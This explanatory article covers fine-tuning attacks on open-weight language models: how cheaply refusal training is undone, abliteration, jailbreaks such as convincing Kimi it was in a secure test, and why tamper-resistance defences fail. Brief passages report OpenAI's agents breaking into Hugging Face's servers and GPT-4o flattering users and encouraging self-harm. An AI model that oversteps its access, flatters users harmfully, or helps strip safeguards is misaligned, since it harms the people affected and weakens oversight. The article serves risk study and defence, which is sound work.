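# Fine-tuning attacks on open-weight AI models: who can make a released model unsafe, and what harm could follow

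## Open weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains a downloaded copy further so that it complies with requests its developer taught it to refuse, or gets better at harmful tasks. Moonshot AI in Beijing and Amazon in the United States released open-weight models in late 2026 that trail the best commercial systems by months on common tests. How dangerous such releases are depends first on which protections a developer can build into the model file and which stay on the developer's servers.

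### What training puts into the weights

A language model turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with its weights, by multiplication and addition, to calculate a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at each step, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

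Training means finding good values for the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of real text, again and again, across trillions of fragments. Each prediction gets an error score, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program then shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

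new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The model learns grammar, geography, programming and chemistry all through this one rule. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

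A pretrained model continues text, and developers use post-training to teach it to answer questions. They train the model on example conversations, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Post-training can take a long time and change a model a great deal. For example, IT之家 reported that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by putting its earlier model, Kimi K3, through a large round of reinforcement learning that covered hundreds of fields.

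Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that most open and closed models go through some training of this sort, which steers them away from subjects such as weapons and drug-making (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but does not reliably delete what it learned in pretraining, so a model that declines to explain something may still have the knowledge to do so.

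Fine-tuning applies the same update rule to a finished model, with new examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. Suppose a public library wants help answering email enquiries and has a few thousand old ones on file, each with a librarian's reply. An ordinary model, asked about local flood records, writes four paragraphs on floods in general. After the library fine-tunes a copy on its old correspondence, the model's reply is two sentences in the house style, with a question about which parish the reader means and a mention of the map room. Pretraining had already taught the model English and what a flood is, so the new examples only changed how it answers enquiries.

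Malicious fine-tuning is the same procedure with different examples. A user can also edit the weights directly, without further training, so that the model stops refusing requests. The result is called an abliterated model (from "ablation" and "obliteration"). Tampering is the general term for any change to a model's weights or internal workings that weakens its safeguards.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

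A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls. Customers reach it through the developer's products or through a programming interface (API). Some developers also sell a fine-tuning API, which lets customers fine-tune the model without receiving its weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared AI models to a helper in comments to CBS News. Some companies control all of the customer's dealings with the helper, he said, while others let the customer take the helper home.

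"Open-source" is a stricter label than "open-weight", although journalists and companies often use the terms interchangeably. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires developers to release the code for processing the data, training the model and running it, along with enough detail about the training data for others to recreate something similar. Few leading models qualify. CBS News describes Moonshot's Kimi as both open-weight and open-source, but NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the training data's size, collection method and labelling method as undisclosed.

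Licences add another restriction. Moonshot lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Amazon's licence for its Ergo model grants similar freedoms subject to an acceptable use policy, as Business Standard reported in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Such terms constrain companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they don't prevent anyone from running the model on a private machine.

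At the start of December 2026, K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model and Ergo the strongest American one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trailed closed models, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time. For each open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as K3.1 Pro (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). Other current open-weight models include Z.ai's GLM 5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

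Raschka's lags are shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues quote from work published in 2024 and 2025, and they probably understate somewhat how far the open models trail. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Amazon (2026) found that K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3. The order reversed on software tasks that Amazon had kept out of the training of its own model, Ergo. Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 on those tasks, Ergo 65.4 and K3.1 Pro 58.6. Amazon ran that private test itself, which is a reason for caution about Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro, but hardly a reason to doubt that Opus 5.5 beat Ergo by 20 points. Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave models long tasks, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall. The open models are close to the frontier, though how close depends a good deal on the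 test. For some kinds of misuse the gap hardly matters, because an older and weaker model would be enough.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Some protections are built into the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them. These include refusal training and data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks while trying to keep general coding skill. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company has verified those figures. Moonshot says the filtered model still outperformed its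 predecessor.

External safeguards are separate from a model's weights. A company that hosts a model can filter what users type and what the model writes back, monitor accounts for patterns of misuse, ban people, and place standing instructions in front of every conversation. A developer can also publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can choose not to run it. Casper and colleagues think publishing such tools is worthwhile, but call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

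An independent audit of Kimi K3 shows how one model can reach users both with and without its developer's filter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested the model once on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active, and once from the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter. The model's step-by-step reasoning was switched on in the first test and off in the second, so a difference between the results cannot measure the filter's effect alone. The second set-up, which required no tampering, is the ordinary situation of anyone who runs downloaded weights.

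Cappos told CBS News that with an open-weight model the safeguards are "gone" and "effectively meaningless". That is about right for external safeguards, but a freshly downloaded model still refuses many requests because it was trained to. It keeps refusing until someone changes its weights or manipulates the conversation. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards while keeping the model useful. It is defined in terms of effort because Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. On that view, a developer can at best hope to make the work onerous.

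A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Unlike tampering, it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Moonshot's older Kimi 2.6, interfering with its standing instructions and convincing it that it was running in a secure test environment. By Mindgard's account, the model then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, but there the developer may notice the attempt, patch the weakness and close the account. The developer can't see what users do with downloaded weights, and a user who has tampered with the refusals no longer needs a jailbreak.

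### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. For fine-tuning attacks, it needs to cover the attacker, their goal, access and resources, and what they would otherwise use.

A fraudster working alone, with no training in machine learning, might want large numbers of convincing scam messages in a language he doesn't speak. This doesn't require a very capable model. He could use a chat window, a fine-tuning API, a full set of weights, or a copy that someone else has already modified. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and those who download these models don't need the skills it took to modify them. His options also depend on his money, time, expertise and hardware. K3.1 Pro would be a poor choice because its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes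 even when compressed, far too much for a home graphics card, but a small model would be enough. If no open-weight model existed, he could jailbreak a closed one, use translation software, or pay a native speaker.

Someone trying to build a biological weapon also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and could consult textbooks, journals and trained colleagues instead of the model. An experiment can therefore show that a modified model answers questions it used to refuse without establishing whether it would help any actual attacker.

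### The argument in five premises

The worry about fine-tuning attacks on open-weight models comes down to an argument with five premises:

1. Users can remove the safeguards cheaply.
2. The model stays capable afterwards.
3. People exist who want to do this and can.
4. The result helps them do serious harm beyond what their alternatives allow.
5. Nobody can take a release back.

If all five hold, publishing the weights of a capable model enables some people to do serious harm they otherwise could not, and the developer cannot correct the mistake later.

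Researchers can test premises 1 and 2 on a computer. The two belong together because removing a model's refusals would matter little if it also destroyed the model's ability to reason or write code. "Cheaply" here means with little skill and time as well as little money. Premise 3 is about people, so evidence for it has to come from criminal cases, online communities and what is known about groups that have sought weapons.

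Premise 4 involves two comparisons. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what attackers can already do with existing models and other tools. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, a new release may give a novice uplift over having no model, yet add almost no marginal risk.

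Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies would still work.

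The argument leaves out the benefits of release, so someone can accept all five premises and still favour release. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter acknowledging that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urging American policymakers not to prohibit them. The companies argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that open release lets more people find and fix weaknesses. That summer, for example, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used such models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its forensic work as an attack and blocked it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, responded to the letter days after it was published. He disputed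 its claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought it "at least as likely" that the opposite would prove true.

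## Why refusals can be trained away cheaply

Refusal training changes a model much less than pretraining does. That difference explains most of the evidence on the first two premises, that users can remove the safeguards cheaply and that the model stays capable afterwards.

### A thin layer over retained knowledge

A model trained on thousands of pages about locks can explain how to pick one. Refusal training teaches it to open its reply with an apology instead, but this training mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens, or text fragments, of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this "shallow safety alignment". In one experiment, the researchers took a model without safety training and made it more likely to begin with a stock refusal. This alone made it about as safe as a model with full safety training.

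The trick works because every token depends on the ones before it. After "I'm sorry, but I can't", the likeliest continuation is more refusal. After "Sure, start by", it is the instructions. In symbols:

P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest of reply | opening)

Refusal training makes the first factor very small for harmful requests and leaves the second largely as pretraining made it.

A toy example shows how little it takes to undo refusal training. Suppose a model answered the question about locks 90% of the time before refusal training and 1% of the time afterwards. A model chooses its next token by comparing scores, and the gap between two scores corresponds to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of complying. Refusal training therefore lowered the log-odds from 2.2 to −4.6, a shift of about 6.8.

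Now someone fine-tunes the model on replies that begin by complying. Applied to the log-odds z alone, the usual update rule becomes:

new z = old z + η · (1 − p)

The push is strongest when compliance is rare, because 1 − p is then close to 1. With η set to 1, the chance of complying reaches about 60% after six steps and passes 90% at the fifteenth. Real fine-tuning changes many weights at once, in far smaller steps, so these figures don't predict how many steps it would take. Still, a small change to the weights may be enough to make a model that refuses 99 times out of 100 comply nearly always.

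Missing knowledge would be much harder to restore. Suppose a useful answer depends on 20 specific facts, each a single token, and a model that never learned them has to pick each one from a thousand equally plausible candidates. Its prediction error is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, per fact and 138 in total, compared with 4.6 for the refusing model on the compliant opening. Training on compliant replies about other subjects could reduce the refusing model's error, but it wouldn't teach the other model any of the 20 facts.

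*ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper from October, still treats shallow alignment as a known property of current models, although it cites the 2024 work for that and not a new survey. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) likewise describes the first few tokens as decisive for the safety of the whole reply. It adds that defenders can exploit this as well as attackers, for instance by protecting the first two or five tokens while the model writes. That may help on a company's own servers, but anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the protection out.

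*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through a reply, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The further the reply had gone, the more clearly this activity separated harmful replies from harmless ones. So the refusal may be shallow while the model's internal representation of harm runs much deeper. A company hosting the model could use this signal to stop a harmful reply midway. The signal offers less protection once the weights are public, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

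### The attacker's two conditions

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, express the attacker's aim with two averages. The harmful loss, L_h, is the model's average prediction error on pairs of harmful requests and replies that fulfil them. The capability loss, L_c, is its average prediction error on tasks that measure general ability. An attacker who starts from the released weights θ is looking for new weights θ′ such that:

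L_h(θ′) < L_h(θ), while L_c(θ′) ≈ L_c(θ)

The second condition rules out many apparent successes. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and picked the run that produced the most harmful-looking replies, regardless of its other effects on the model. The model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to nearly every request but can give little useful help.

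If refusals are shallow, however, the two conditions seldom conflict. The attacker mostly needs to change how replies begin, and can leave alone the parts of the model that do arithmetic or write code. Defenders have tried to change this either by keeping the harmful loss high whatever the attacker does or by making the capability loss rise whenever the harmful loss falls.

Neither average shows that the harmful replies are correct. A model can match the style of dangerous instructions but get the substance wrong, and the automated graders in these experiments can miss such errors. The grader that Hossain and colleagues used scores each reply from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A high score is good evidence that the model no longer refuses, but weaker evidence that its answer is correct.

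### Deliberate removal

Researchers had established by 2023 that refusal training is easy to remove. Yang and colleagues reported this that year in *Shadow Alignment: The Ease of Subverting Safely-Aligned Language Models*. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the results now matter mainly as a baseline for judging whether newer models and deliberate defences have made removal any harder.

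Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest experiments so far, testing 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against attack. They tampered with each model in nine ways, some using harmful training data and some using harmless data. For each pairing of model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on the knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth.

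Every model failed, each with a worst result above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The success also carried over to new requests in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, where the graders scored replies to 1,000 harmful requests that the attacker had not trained on. One would expect this if fine-tuning mostly restores a general willingness to answer.

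The computing an attack needs includes the search for settings that work. A careless first attempt may leave refusals in place or damage the model, and the researchers' results are for an attacker who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. Even with that search, an attack takes far less computing than pretraining. Zloczower and colleagues' longest attack went through 9,000 examples three times. If the average reply ran to 500 tokens, that would be 13.5 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the trillions in a typical pretraining run. Forty such attempts would use well under a thousandth.

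Nearly all of these experiments, though, used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion. Hossain and colleagues ran shorter searches on two larger models and found no sign that larger models resist the attack better. The same kind of attack took Llama 3 to 0.83 at 8 billion weights and 0.93 at 70 billion, and Qwen3 to 0.81 at 8 billion and 0.86 at 32 billion. Going from 70 billion to 2.8 trillion is still a long extrapolation. A bigger model also needs more hardware for every step, so the attack can be cheap relative to pretraining and still cost more than a hobbyist can afford.

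Abliteration does without training altogether, by weakening the internal signal that leads to a refusal.

### Accidental erosion

People also weaken safeguards without meaning to, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in another 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Hossain and colleagues found the same with newer models, where fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness scores with little loss of ability. For the ordinary 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, the average harmfulness score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

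Harmless data can weaken refusals, plausibly because it shows the model only helpful replies. When the public library fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence, every training example shows a librarian helping a reader who asked for something. The updates make a helpful opening more likely in general, and this partly carries over to harmful requests because the same weights produce the openings of those replies. The library's staff would have no reason to notice, because they test the model on flood records and opening hours.

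The gap between 0.35 and 0.85 matters for the threat model. Accidental erosion makes a model refuse less reliably, but someone with bad intentions can do much more damage to its refusals with little extra effort. Accidental erosion is probably more common, since people mainly fine-tune models for ordinary purposes. It is also easier to defend against, because nobody is trying to defeat the defence.

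### Can developers make refusals stick?

The obvious reply to all this is that developers could train models to resist tampering. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made the best-known attempt, a method they call TAR. It rehearses the attack before release. The developer first scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous material, so that it does badly on questions about it. Then the training program fine-tunes a simulated copy as an attacker would, measures how much the attack achieved, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this hundreds of times. The quantity to minimise is:

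λ₁ · (average of L_resist over simulated attacks) + λ₂ · L_retain

L_resist is high when a simulated attack succeeds, L_retain is high when the model loses ordinary ability, and the two λs set how much each term counts. L_retain is necessary because a developer could otherwise make any model tamper-resistant by replacing its weights with random numbers.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, using multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge without containing it. Random guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. TAR lowered that to 28.1%, and the average after 26 different fine-tuning attacks was still only 35.2%. Models treated with earlier knowledge-removal methods scored between about 61% and 66% after the same attacks. TAR's results were similar for chemistry and cybersecurity, with averages of 27.1%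 and 28.6% after the attacks.

These striking numbers come from the experiments on knowledge, and the same method did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, an ordinary refusal-trained Llama 3 complied with 72.5% of harmful test requests on average, and the TAR version with 63.9%. TAR also made the models considerably worse at ordinary tasks. Accuracy on general questions fell by 10.6 percentage points on average in the knowledge experiments, and the model's score for ordinary conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 in the refusal experiments. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that some kinds of fine-tuning got past the defence, and expected later work to fix this easily.

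Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then retested this defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the published TAR model for biology, the original code and three of the original attacks, and ran each attack five times with the training examples in a different random order. In the original work, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had recovered a score of about 45%. In the retest, the most successful run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before the defence was added. The original figures all fell within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported their results correctly, but they had not repeated the attacks with enough random variation to see how often the defence would break.

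An attacker needs only one successful run, so an average over many attacks can make a model look safer than it is. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, the biology test counted 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. A defence could beat most of these attacks and still fail against an attacker who tries a few variations.

Qi and colleagues tested a second defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. Its creators had reported that the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the examples in different random orders, the worst runs at two of the three settings left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

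They also fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that the defence had been designed to leave alone, and most of its score on the hazardous questions came back. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful question-answering. Training of this kind cannot teach a model facts that are absent from the examples, so the defences had probably made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. With an early version of the TAR model, the testers could reach some of it without fine-tuning. The model scored at chance when they read off its preferred answer letter, but above 45% when they put the question in its usual chat format and read its full reply.

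Like refusal training, these "unlearning" methods leave most of the knowledge in the weights. Data filtering, the approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), instead keeps the material out of pretraining.

Hossain and colleagues found TAR somewhat more effective than the retest did. The published version's worst harmfulness score after tampering was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama 3. But even before any attack, its accuracy on the knowledge and reasoning test was about 18%, against 45% for the original. About eight points of that drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. When they applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two. Six other defences did no better overall. Two of them severely damaged the Llama models' general ability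 and still left the models highly vulnerable to tampering.

According to Casper and colleagues' review, which Hossain and colleagues quote, papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning, but the best of these defences last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

### Why resistance fades with more training

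Zloczower and colleagues argue that fixing the particular weakness in each broken defence misses a more basic problem, which is that the developer acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every update after it. For example, if a defence survives 1,000 steps of training, the attacker can run 3,000.

One study examined 15 defences against attackers who want a model to have low loss on harmful answers and keep its general ability. It sorted the defences by which of these two conditions each tries to block. Anchoring defences try to keep the loss on harmful answers high. Self-destruction defences let it fall but try to make general ability fall with it. One of these trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent, irrelevant text, so that anyone who retrains those answers also damages the model's ability to follow instructions.

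The defences rely on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some keep refusals stable as long as the weights stay within a certain distance of their starting values. Others scramble the internal representations that exist at release. TAR and several others prepare the model for a short simulated attack, and a few tie harmful learning to a loss of ability through links that training can undo. In an anchoring defence, the loss on harmful data might be nearly flat around the released weights, so the first updates achieve very little. Further updates may then move the weights to a region where the loss falls steeply. Zloczower and colleagues offer this as one possible mechanism and don't claim to have shown it for every method.

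To test the idea, the researchers built six of the defences into four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They attacked each of the 24 defended models at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run. They varied only the length and speed of the attack, so a cleverer attacker can't explain any of the results.

All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, at the highest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so after three passes through the data the defences had made practically no difference.

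"All 72" sounds more uniform than the results were. The smallest rise was only 0.022, which would hardly interest an attacker, and some runs produced a model that was more harmful but also much less able. Four of the runs at the highest speed give an idea of the spread:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
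| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

General ability here is average accuracy on 600 questions from four standard tests. The Vaccine run was ideal for the attacker, because the model lost most of its refusals and scored better than before. CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, reduced the attacked model's ability, though probably not enough to deter anyone. VAA on Qwen3 came closer to making the model lose its ability when attacked, even though its designers meant it to anchor the model. On Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of an early Mistral model, VAA held throughout. But adding VAA would have reduced Zephyr's general ability by more than a third from its undefended score of 0.664, even before the attack began.

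The experiment's limits could make current defences look either better or worse than they are. Each run used a single random order, and Qi and colleagues' retests are a reason not to rely on any one run. Zloczower and colleagues tested none of the defences that work purely by scrambling internal representations, and VAA might have failed on Zephyr if they had continued their longest attack. They conclude that current defences mostly delay malicious fine-tuning. Even that may overstate the defences' effect, since in most of the defended runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, about when it rose in the undefended models.

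### What a higher cost would still achieve

People buy locks even though any lock can be broken. Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance to the ratings for residential safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools, but buyers know what it means. A comparable claim about a model would specify how much computing and which kinds of tampering the safeguard can withstand, and how much ability the model loses when the safeguard fails. Zloczower and colleagues would add a check from earlier security research, which is to lengthen the attack and see whether it works better.

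Defences look most useful against weak attacks and accidental damage. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences to resist a weakened attack, which used far fewer steps and a small share of harmful data. On Qwen3, one defence cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The gains on the Llama models were smaller, from 0.56 to 0.41 in one case and from 0.39 to 0.22 in another. Against the full-strength attack, no defence they tried brought harmfulness below 0.82. A developer who adopted such a defence might still protect the library from accidentally making its own model unsafe, which Qi and colleagues count as real progress.

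How much a defence helps against deliberate attackers depends on what they can afford. Suppose a defence multiplied the cost of removing refusals by 50. A determined hobbyist might still manage it on a small model, where the original cost is trivial. On a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs expensive hardware for every attempt, the same increase could make it unaffordable for most individuals, though not for companies, well-funded groups and governments. A defence that makes success depend on luck adds to the cost, because the attacker has to pay for several runs and work out which of the resulting models is any good.

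But only one person has to get past the defence, because everyone else can download the result. A defence that deters 99 attackers out of 100 would therefore reduce the number of modified models much more than the number of people who can get one. These defences also make the model worse for every ordinary user. TAR lowers accuracy by about 10 points, which would make a model uncompetitive with rivals a few months ahead of it. A company would have to accept that loss for a safeguard that other researchers broke by running the same attack five times.

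## Whether fine-tuning can add dangerous skills

A model without refusals will attempt any request, but it may still get the answer wrong. The chance that it gives useful help is a product of two factors:

P(useful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is correct | model complies)

Removing refusals makes a model willing to help with dangerous tasks. To make it better at those tasks, an attacker has to teach it facts or give it practice.

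Testers can learn almost nothing about a model's ability from the refusal rate of its released version. Suppose two models each comply with 1% of dangerous requests, but when they comply, one answers correctly 40% of the time and the other 5%. Testers would get useful answers to 0.4% of requests from the first model and 0.05% from the second, and they would need a very long test to notice the difference. Once someone removes the refusals, the figures become 40% and 5%.

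### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised other developers for testing only the version they release, when a determined attacker would use a modified one. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as such an attacker might before OpenAI released it in August 2025. On a test of long written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert level of about 20%.

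The researchers assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They also assumed that this attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because an attacker who could would gain little from the release. The team used OpenAI's own training software, which few outsiders could match.

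Wallace and colleagues tried two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The first, anti-refusal training, rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. The second aimed to make the model better in one field by having it practice with a web browser and specialist material for biology, or on hacking exercises for cybersecurity. They point out that a company may also improve these skills by accident when it fine-tunes a model for ordinary science or security work.

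To judge marginal risk, they compared the result with three open-weight models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", which the company defines as the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

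The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on one of the four main biology tests and worse on the rest:

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
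| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Higher than all three |

On four further tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points.

Biology scores rose substantially during the fine-tuning, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing questions and to its use of a browser. They wrote extra training material on finding errors in protocols because the model trailed human experts most on that task. The model still fell short of the expert score of 54%. Taking its most common answer from several attempts at the same question didn't help either.

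Cybersecurity training achieved even less. The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, four of them rated easy, where an attacker must carry out several steps in sequence. Every model scored 0% on these unless it received hints.

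Fine-tuning could not help by removing refusals, because the original gpt-oss had never refused in the cybersecurity tests. Browsing also helped little, since the model didn't try it in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks of this sort, so a little more training didn't change much. The researchers tried several other methods, including training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, and none added more than four percentage points.

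### What 367 attempts would mean

A model that usually fails may still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts per challenge gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. They fitted this curve to its scores:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how far repeated attempts fail in the same way. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but when α is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. For example, if p were 10%, the curve would reach 75% after about 13 attempts with α at 1, but only after about 173 with α at 0.5. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. That figure is extrapolated from far fewer attempts, so the exact number deserves little weight.

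Needing hundreds of attempts is a minor obstacle for someone who searches open-source code for flaws on a private machine, because each failure uses only some computing time and nobody else sees it. On a company's live network, a failed attempt can set off an alarm or prompt the defenders to close the gap, so Wallace and colleagues expect the number of attempts to deter anyone who needs to stay hidden. But an attacker may be able to reduce this risk by doing the trial and error offline, on a copy of the same software, before approaching the live system.

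### How far the gpt-oss result reaches

OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, without significantly advancing the frontier. The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. They fine-tuned gpt-oss but none of the rival open-weight models, which probably exaggerates its lead. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Most of the biology tests are also harmless stand-ins for the work an attacker would need to do.

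METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before publication. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. The review was deliberately narrow. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and wasn't asked whether OpenAI should release the model.

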